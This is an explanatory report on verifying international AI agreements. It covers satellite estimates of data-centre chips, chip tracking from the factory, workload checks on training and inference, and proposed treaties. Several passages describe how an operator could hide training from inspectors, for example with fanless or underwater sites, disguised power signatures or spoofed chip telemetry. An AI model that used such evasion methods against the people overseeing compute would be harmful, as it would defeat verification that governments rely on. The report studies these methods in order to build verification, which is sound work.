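The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. If every rack in the three buildings were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000. The type of chip matters more than how full the racks are. Cottier and Bye assume that nearly all the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, at 0.76 H100e each. SpaceX's Colossus 2 gets about 1,180 H100e per megawatt, on Epoch AI's figures, compared with about 480 at Horinger. With the chips used at Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts would support around 200,000 H100e, and the buildings could look the same from above.

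Cottier and Bye checked that Huawei could have supplied the chips. The number they estimate would be about 11 per cent of the 910Cs sold by March 2026, which seems reasonable for one of the largest AI sites in China. But Horinger was never a secret. Construction began after an official ceremony, and a local government announced the completion of one building. The case is good evidence that outsiders can measure a known site to within a factor of two or so, but it is only weak evidence that they could find an unknown one.

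### What changes when the owner wants to hide?

An owner could make a data centre harder to find by avoiding visible cooling fans, the most obvious clue. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings. Amazon presumably chose the design for commercial reasons, so an owner who was trying to hide could do at least as well. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space, but an owner who cared more about secrecy than cost could still use one by leaving the racks half empty.

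AI chips could also be hidden in a known data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Horinger suggests that this is too pessimistic when the AI halls have much denser cooling than their neighbours. Spreading the chips thinly among ordinary servers would make the cooling less distinctive, but the longer connections between chips would make training less efficient.

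An underground data centre would still have to get rid of its heat, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed sites. However, an owner could disguise the waste heat by releasing it through a factory that already gives off heat. Governments also have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, which might work on a buried data centre, though this is only an expectation.

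Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined the possibility of a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. Submarine cables could easily carry the 150 to 200 megawatts needed, and cold water would help with cooling. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour, and fixing many common faults requires someone to unplug or clean a part. The owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment or accept long delays.

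Teague and colleagues conclude that heat would probably not reveal an operating underwater data centre unless the water was shallow and calm. Construction would be easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables required, and commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position. The largest underwater project in the study, off Shanghai, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and is only partly submerged. Teague and colleagues think a government hiding a data centre would more likely build it underground or disguise it as ordinary industry.

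### Counting chips from the factory

A hidden data centre needs AI chips. If an overseer knew how many had been made and could account for nearly all of them, the number left over would show the most computing power anyone could be hiding.

Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and about 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies or unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. To rule out a single hidden site with 10,000 average chips, an overseer would have to account for all but one chip in 2,000. Broken and discarded chips alone could make that difficult.

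New chips should be easier to track, because TSMC dominates both the manufacture of advanced processors and the packaging that joins them to their memory, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and halting production at any factory whose chips can't be tracked this way. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible for now. If the tracking worked, governments would have to search for hidden sites only once, to find chips sold before it began.

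The tracking could fail if a chipmaker is mistaken about who its customer is, as TSMC was. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei, believing that it was supplying another Chinese firm. RAND estimates their combined computing power at about 1 million H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. Some of those dies may now be in Horinger. A count of the dies as they left the factory would have included them all but recorded the wrong owner, so an overseer would also have to confirm where chips end up.

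### Insiders and inspectors

Insiders often reveal what satellite images cannot show. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* recounts that people familiar with the project told Bloomberg about the Chinese developer DeepSeek's plan for a site of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia more than a year before it could begin operating. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. This huge commercial project would have involved far more people than a secret 10-megawatt site.

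*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger kinds of evidence. Three of its six main "layers" of verification depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology and have precedents in other fields, so governments could start using them fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well staff can lie. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but other countries may find it hard to check what they report.

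If a treaty gave inspectors the right to enter a building, they could settle most doubts about whether it contains AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan its visits. Data-centre inspectors could do the same for large sites. When looking for smaller sites, they would have far more buildings to consider and less reason to suspect any of them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared data centres does.

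## Can an outsider check what a data centre is computing?

Inspectors who know where a data centre is and how many chips it has may still not know what the chips are doing. The same H100s can train a large model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. Inspectors could find out by reading the developer's code, data and model weights, but few developers would show such valuable secrets to a rival government. Workload verification means checking from outside what kind of computation a data centre is doing.

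Baker and colleagues divide the task at a declared site into two parts. The first is confirming that the operator's reported jobs ran as reported, and the second is confirming that it ran nothing else. Rerunning a reported job can expose a false report, but it cannot reveal unreported jobs. A power meter may show that a site is training something, but not what.

One 2025 proposal combines layers of verification that depend on people with three technical ones: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things like power. According to the proposal, a state could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes most of its methods as years away from use, but adds that physical access can often make up for missing technology.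 Several experiments have since produced working prototypes of parts of these proposals, mostly on a small scale.

### Shavit's scheme

Much of this work builds on a scheme from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). While a model trains, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. The chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would copy that part at random moments. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would record a hash of it, a short code that in practice only the same data can produce. The hash does not reveal the weights, but an inspector could use it later to check that the owner has handed over the real copy.

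The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would choose chips at random and either visit them or have the servers, with sensitive storage removed, sent to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the hashes of the weights. For each hash, the developer would have to supply the record of the run that produced those weights, and the two sides would test the record by securely re-running parts of the run.

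Inspectors could use an authentic record to check the size of the run, whether the training data included code for cyber-attacks, and whether the finished model scored above an agreed limit on a test.

Shavit assumes that the developer will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, so refusing to cooperate would suggest guilt. The paper describes a high-level design with open problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. AI chips are also used for other scientific computing, and firmware cannot easily recognise a training run, so some chips would have to be exempt. An owner with unlimited physical access could probably defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would have to examine the hardware.

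### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors do not need to check every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. If 1 per cent of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors check 300 at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The total number of chips hardly affects how many checks are needed, so 300 checks work about as well for an owner with 3 million chips as for one with 30,000. If only 0.1 per cent of the chips took part, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

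This calculation assumes that every misused chip carries evidence. Shavit allows for chips that happened not to save a snapshot. In simplified form, the number of checks over the length of the run is

checks = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − u × v),

where p is the desired probability of detection, u is the share of chips the run used, and v is the chance that such a chip saved a snapshot during the monitoring period. In Shavit's example, chips save one every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, so v is about 0.95. That raises the number of checks in the 1 per cent case from 298 to 314.

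Shavit calculates that about 770 checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of roughly 10²⁵ operations at a company with 100,000 H100s, even if the company spread the run over a year on just over 300 chips. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3's, about a thirtieth as large, would take about 24,000 checks.

Sampling is easiest when a run uses all the chips at a site. Shavit counts only snapshots saved after a run reaches the legal threshold, because earlier ones can't show that the developer continued past it. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical Johor data centre trained on all 16,000 H100s for 48 days, twice as long as it takes to reach 10²⁵ operations. About 91 per cent of the chips would have saved a snapshot in the second half of the run, so checking two randomly chosen chips would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

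Cheating with a small share of the chips is harder to detect but less useful. One per cent of the Johor chips would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, but 1 per cent of the chips at a company with a million H100s could do so in under six weeks.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year to detect any run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 checks each, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world probably has about that much AI compute now. As the amount grows, the number of checks will grow too, unless governments raise the threshold.

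### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors cannot test a training record by repeating the whole run. Doing so would take as much computing as the original, and *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs with different random starting weights produce different, equally valid models. Short stretches are easier to check because repeating a few training steps from the same saved starting point, with the same data in the same order, gives the same result apart from small rounding differences.

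Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that fingerprints the model at every training step and replays randomly chosen steps. To make the fingerprint, the system multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix, which gives a much smaller set of numbers. It then adds a hash of these numbers to a signed chain of records. A developer who secretly changed the weights would either alter the fingerprint or have to change so many weights that a replay would probably expose the change.

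They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). With it, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A purely cryptographic proof would require less trust, but the fastest such system they cite takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters.

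The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify it. That assumption may be good enough for their purpose of making published research more trustworthy, but a government could put far more effort into breaking the program than a researcher would. A 19 per cent slowdown would also be expensive on a frontier run. The certificates cover only the runs that a developer submits, so inspectors would still need snapshots or sensors to find the others.

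### Re-running answers to users

An operator might claim that its chips are only serving customers. Inspectors could test this by rerunning a random sample of requests through the declared model. If the answers match, the operator's account is probably true.

Rerunning a computation to check it can give a different answer even when the operator is honest. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and changing the order of addition can slightly change the rounding. In one experiment, researchers sent a model the same request 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and got 80 different answers. A dishonest operator could blame rounding for a mismatch that had another cause.

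In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by having the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, which fixes the randomness in how a model chooses its next token (a word or part of one). More than 98 per cent of tokens then matched. For the rest, they measured how far the operator's choice was from the verifier's and combined these measurements over many tokens.

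After 300 tokens, their method could distinguish the declared model from a cheaper version compressed to 4-bit numbers, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Smaller deviations took thousands of tokens to detect, and one was hard to detect when honest operators used a mixture of A100 and H200 chips. The tests covered wrong settings and simulated bugs, which are simpler than a deliberate attempt to hide other work. The method adds nothing to the operator's costs, and checking a finished answer is often three to five times faster than generating it.

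Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced results down to the last bit. This worked as long as the verifier knew the chip model, the software, the number format, how the operator had divided the model among chips, and how many requests it had processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to record one extra number per step. A few software routines were exceptions because they add numbers in an unpredictable order.

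Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the results of four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, so a verifier would not need to own the same chips. Most of these tests used separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, but one covered the whole model.

Comparing answers exactly, including their rounding errors, can reveal hidden work. If an operator secretly processed extra work alongside customers' requests, the rounding would often change and the answers would no longer match. The check is imperfect because some different set-ups gave identical results.

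An operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that it had run the declared model. These proofs still take far too long to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

### Detecting training from its power use

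Power measurements can reveal work that an operator has not reported. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results. They repeat this cycle about once a second, and power use rises and falls with it. Power use during inference is less regular because requests arrive at different times and vary in length. Cloud companies already have to plan for this difference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which synchronised peaks left training clusters with about 3 per cent of their power capacity spare, compared with 21 per cent for inference.

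Three experiments tried to detect training at different distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a simulated meter on the supply to a whole facility.

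| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Current, ten million times a second | Total power, at least twice a second |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | Simulated power use |
| Result without disguise | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms |
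| Result for the hardest disguises | 43–87% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | At least 87% of runs detected over a day, 0.1% false alarms |
| What inspectors must trust | The chip's readings | A probe next to the chip | A meter on the facility's supply |

Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds improving their disguises and then their detector. The detector was right 92 per cent of the time, on average, on types of disguise that were new to it. Its false-alarm rate for undisguised work was about 3 per cent, so 1,000 honest inference jobs would set off about 31 false alarms.

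The larger problem is that an operator controls the software that reports these measurements and could replace them with old or invented ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on hardware that prevents this. A cloud company's tenant does not control the underlying machine, so the method is closer to being usable for checking customers than for inspecting a rival state. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) studies timing and memory measurements for cases where an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer it is attached to.

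Gargiulo and Kulp's method does not rely on the operator's software, but an inspector would have to install the probes inside the servers and would probably have to monitor the site. Their disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested only one card, so it is uncertain how well the detector would work on other chips.

A single meter on a facility's power supply is easier to install and guard, but it also picks up everything else the site is doing. The frequency of the training signal also drifts, because all the chips wait for the slowest one. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, a simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of training runs when the frequency was steady but only 23 per cent when it drifted substantially.

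The 1 per cent false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording. A day has 288 of these, so a compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day if inspectors judged each recording separately. Combining a day's recordings reduces the rate to 0.1 per cent per run.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding training from the meter. Only one worked, and only in an extreme form. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but small-scale tests suggested that the operator would need 93 to 267 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model. The 24-day run in Johor would then take 46 to 88 days on the same chips. A government might accept that delay, but inspectors would also have more time to detect the run.

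These results come from a simulation, so they show only that the method could work. Kimpson and colleagues did not model a battery large enough to flatten the site's power use, or training in which the chips do not work in step. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector. Data-centre and grid operators already want to smooth out the swings in power use for engineering reasons, so the signal could weaken even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

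### Tapping the network

Inspectors could also record the data that travels between chips and check whether it fits the declared work. Baker and colleagues think this would be possible with some existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Both sides would have to examine the recording devices, since a device that can read this traffic could also be used to steal a model.

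*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. A gateway would compute hashes of all data entering or leaving and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the data. The verifier could later choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site handled.

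The gateway has to stop each side from cheating the other. An operator might hide information in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers, so the gateway would change the timing and rewrite those parts. The verifier might try to extract secrets through the gateway, so an optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier received. Both sides would help generate any random numbers the gateway needed. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. This is valuable because, according to a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite, no single technique can give enough assurance that a capable adversary has not tampered with a chip.

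The device is so far only a design. A demonstration version is expected to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. In use, the operator would also have to store all recorded traffic for as long as the agreement required.

A gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving unnoticed, but it would not prevent the training itself. If the operator used a hidden model to answer customers, a re-run with the declared model should expose the difference. The operator's staff could still use the hidden model inside the building, and inspectors would have to make sure that no cable or transmitter bypassed the gateway.

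### Limiting the links between chips

An agreement could limit network traffic instead of monitoring it, so that a group of chips could run finished models but not join a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The paper calls this approach especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. Inspectors would have to examine the cabling and monitor the site to make sure nobody added faster connections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an adjustable limit, which an overseer could raise for operators permitted to do more.

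The method works because text takes up very little space. Suppose a group of chips sends customers 100,000 tokens a second at about 200 bytes each, or 20 megabytes a second. If the same group were helping to train a model with 100 billion parameters, it might have to share a two-byte update for each parameter, or 200 gigabytes. Sending that at 20 megabytes a second would take nearly three hours, whereas chips in an ordinary training cluster exchange updates about once a second. Working alone, a group of 128 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed would need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

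*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that this barrier may not last, citing DeepMind research that trained models across distant sites with about a hundredth of the usual communication. That reduction would cut the average delay per training step in the example above from nearly three hours to 100 seconds. This is still far too slow for a frontier run, so a tight limit might still work. But the operator would have good commercial reasons to ask for a looser limit, because images, video and long documents need more capacity than short text answers.

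### Chips that sign reports of their work

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement of which code it is running, so an outsider could in principle check the code without seeing the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the version on Nvidia's H100 the most relevant for AI oversight because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but says it needs more research before governments could rely on it.

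Cloud companies do not yet offer protected execution for many leading models. According to *Beyond Training*, it is not available through Google's service for running Gemini models or through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not document such a feature. *Beyond Training* nevertheless estimates that companies could comply with a requirement for protected inference within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure.

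Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but also to raise the most serious security problems. A government would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, which may be difficult if both are in a rival's territory or under its influence. Scanning samples of the finished chip and comparing the layout with a published design might address this, but researchers have yet to develop a reliable way to do it. Operators might also have to replace chips that are too insecure.

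Another option is to put a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, which would avoid waiting for a new generation. But this would mean opening and modifying a very large number of servers, and an accident could trigger the enclosure and destroy an expensive chip.

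### Accounting for a whole site

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs and use power sensors to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared jobs left little computing time unexplained, the operator could not have hidden a large training run.

The 16,000 chips in Johor provide 5.84 million chip-days a year. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 384,000 chip-days, or 6.6 per cent of that total. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 93 per cent of the site's computing time. If ten such sites each had 1 per cent of their time unexplained, the combined time would be enough for one such run, provided the operator could train a model across all of them. As training across several sites improves, smaller amounts of unexplained time at each site matter more.

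Deciding how long a declared job should have taken is also hard. If an operator reports 30 days for a job that an efficient team could have finished in 20, it may have poor engineers, or it may have used the extra ten days for something else. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with detecting data and code that an operator has designed to make a false record look genuine.

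More access could help inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they could see a site's code temporarily to record what known jobs look like on its machines. Rahman and Tajdari's results support this idea. Their detector was less reliable on unfamiliar types of chip, but once its training data included other runs on the same type of chip, it correctly identified every new undisguised run.

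Re-runs also require a computer that can hold the developer's weights and data without letting the inspectors copy them. Both sides would have to trust it, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically guard. Re-running a 0.1 per cent sample of the Johor site's work would occupy only about 16 H100s, although a very large model might need more than that just to fit in memory. The cluster would release only the result of each check, so the inspectors would learn whether the declared work was genuine without getting a copy of the model.

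## What international agreements have been proposed, and would states accept them?

Foreign inspectors can enter a data centre only if its host government lets them in, so most of the checks on chips, buildings and workloads would need an international agreement. Researchers have drafted several since 2023, from common safety standards backed by trade rules to a worldwide ban on large training runs, but no government has adopted one.

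### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would license developers and data centres. The organisation would audit whether each country's rules met a common minimum and whether its officials enforced them.

One version of that minimum would require a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, or to run a data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Operators would have to account for every AI chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

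Certified countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell them chips. Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country falls short of ICAO's standards. China likewise accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet those standards.

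An import ban would be harder to enforce for AI than for airlines, because planes have to land in the country, whereas people can use a chatbot hosted abroad. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Enforcement would probably depend mostly on refusing to sell chips.

Agreements of this kind often fail because each government hopes that another will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues would make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its own law and risk losing its own certificate. However, if one or two large markets left the agreement, others could follow.

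Governments would also have to agree on the minimum. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on almost everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models their rules cover, so a compute threshold would be new to the rest.

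### The United States and China inspecting each other

An agreement could instead start with the two leading AI powers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines how each could check the other's compliance with a deal, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Each side would declare its data centres, and the other's inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Baker and colleagues give another example of a possible rule, a requirement to test frontier models for the help they could give in obtaining weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before wide release.

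Neither paper sets out penalties. A government that caught the other cheating could abandon the limits too, which is a real threat if both sides wanted them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also raises a reason for the United States to forgo an agreement. If export controls preserved the American lead and developers protected their model weights well enough, the US government could control frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while. That period would depend on the size of the lead, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, then put at around six months.

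### A worldwide cap on training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, is the strictest and most detailed of these designs. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable.

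The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unregulated. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. A training run on the 16,000 H100s in the hypothetical Johor data centre would pass the monitoring threshold in about 35 minutes and the upper limit in two and a half days.

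Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents into a declared and monitored site. One standard Nvidia rack is well over that size. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their machines to a bigger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think it tolerable to leave smaller clusters alone, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the agreement's upper limit on training compute. They would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research into better training methods, which developers could use to get round the limit.

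An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and could change the thresholds for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. Every run in the monitored range would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

If a government had credible information about a secret project, it could request a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 of these a year. The Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries could still rely on their intelligence agencies, but the power to block inspections is a serious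 gap in a treaty designed for two governments that do not trust each other.

Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the forbidden project by other means. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, where they are easier to disable. But a government asked to declare its data centres may think it would be giving its rivals a list of targets.

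An earlier proposal for a worldwide limit, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also contains a draft moratorium, with elements borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

### An agency on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for a similar body for AI. OpenAI's leaders also supported one that May in *Governance of superintelligence*, which suggested that it should inspect and audit projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute.

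Such an agency would send its own inspectors to developers and data centres, whereas Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to national regulators. They argue that countries with leading developers would worry less about losing secrets if their own officials did the inspecting, and that those officials could respond faster to a violation.

The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, but it can refer them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI agency with the same arrangement could do little about a breach by either country.

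| Design | What it limits | Who inspects | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | Unlicensed training and data centres | National regulators, audited by an international body | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| US-China agreement (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | Whatever the two agree, such as large training runs | Each country inspects the other | Left open |
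| Worldwide cap (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, unmonitored clusters, some research | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Agency on the IAEA model | Whatever its treaty covers | The agency's own staff | Referral to the Security Council |

### How far do AI chips resemble enriched uranium?

The comparison between enriched uranium and advanced AI chips works best for supply. Both take rare equipment to make, few places can make them, and inspectors can follow them from the factory to the user. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, which shows that it is possible to account for a dangerous input worldwide. Chips might be easier to count than uranium, since each can carry a serial number.

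The comparison with nuclear safeguards works less well for monitoring how chips are used. An inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a weapon typically needs about 90 per cent. Examining an AI chip does not show whether its owner is training a forbidden model, so inspectors would need to verify the workloads it runs. AI chips also have far more legitimate users than enriched uranium does. With a limit of 16 chips, an ordinary university could easily own a cluster that it had to declare.

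Another difference is that a country needs more uranium to build a second bomb, whereas a developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing. Inspectors who arrive a month after an illegal training run may therefore be too late, even if they seize every chip.

The fast obsolescence of AI chips would both help and hinder an international agreement. A hidden stock of chips loses most of its value within several years, whereas enriched uranium hidden decades ago would still be usable today. But companies add new chips so quickly that inspectors would never have a settled inventory. Negotiations could also take too long. The START treaty of 1991 took nine years of intermittent talks, and an agreement on AI chips that took as long would set rules for hardware no longer in use.

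Private companies own most AI compute, unlike nuclear weapons, which governments own. This is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because the Chemical Weapons Convention also affected private industry, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply. Scher and colleagues add that the US government could take over chips if necessary, provided it paid the owners fair compensation.

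The political difference matters more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. As Trager and colleagues point out, the nuclear powers shared an interest in enforcing that promise. A cap on AI training would bind the leading powers first, so it would be more like the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles and inspected each other's. Those inspections could be very intrusive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, large vehicles leaving a former missile factory. The treaty held for three decades before the United States withdrew in 2019.

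The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might be too weak a model for MIRI's agreement. It has 191 parties and probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

### Which countries would have to join?

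No agreement on large training runs could work without the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI compute. China hosts far less, but it has leading developers and its own chip industry, so other states could not control it just by threatening to cut off its access to foreign chips.

Tracking new chips would also need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, and from South Korea for memory. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

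How much the remaining countries matter depends on the threshold. At the speed assumed for the Johor cluster, 1,000 H100s would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. Those chips are less than 0.01 per cent of the world's AI compute, so dozens of countries could plausibly obtain enough to break the cap. Far fewer could break a limit of 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up with today's frontier. They would bring other countries in by letting only members own or make AI chips in large quantities. Trager and colleagues would start with a small group of willing countries and hope that access to its markets attracted the rest.

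### Why governments might refuse

The first obstacle to an agreement is mistrust. A government that limits its own developers while a rival carries on gains little safety and loses ground. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both the United States and China retreating from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. Reliable verification would help, but the technical methods are not ready, and governments have little reason to fund them while no agreement is in sight. A disaster or a near miss could change that quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

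Inspections also put secrets at risk. According to Trager and colleagues, some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would read a developer's training code and data under supervision and could not take away any storage device, but they could still remember what they read. The United States would have more to open up, while China would have to reveal sites that outsiders know very little about.

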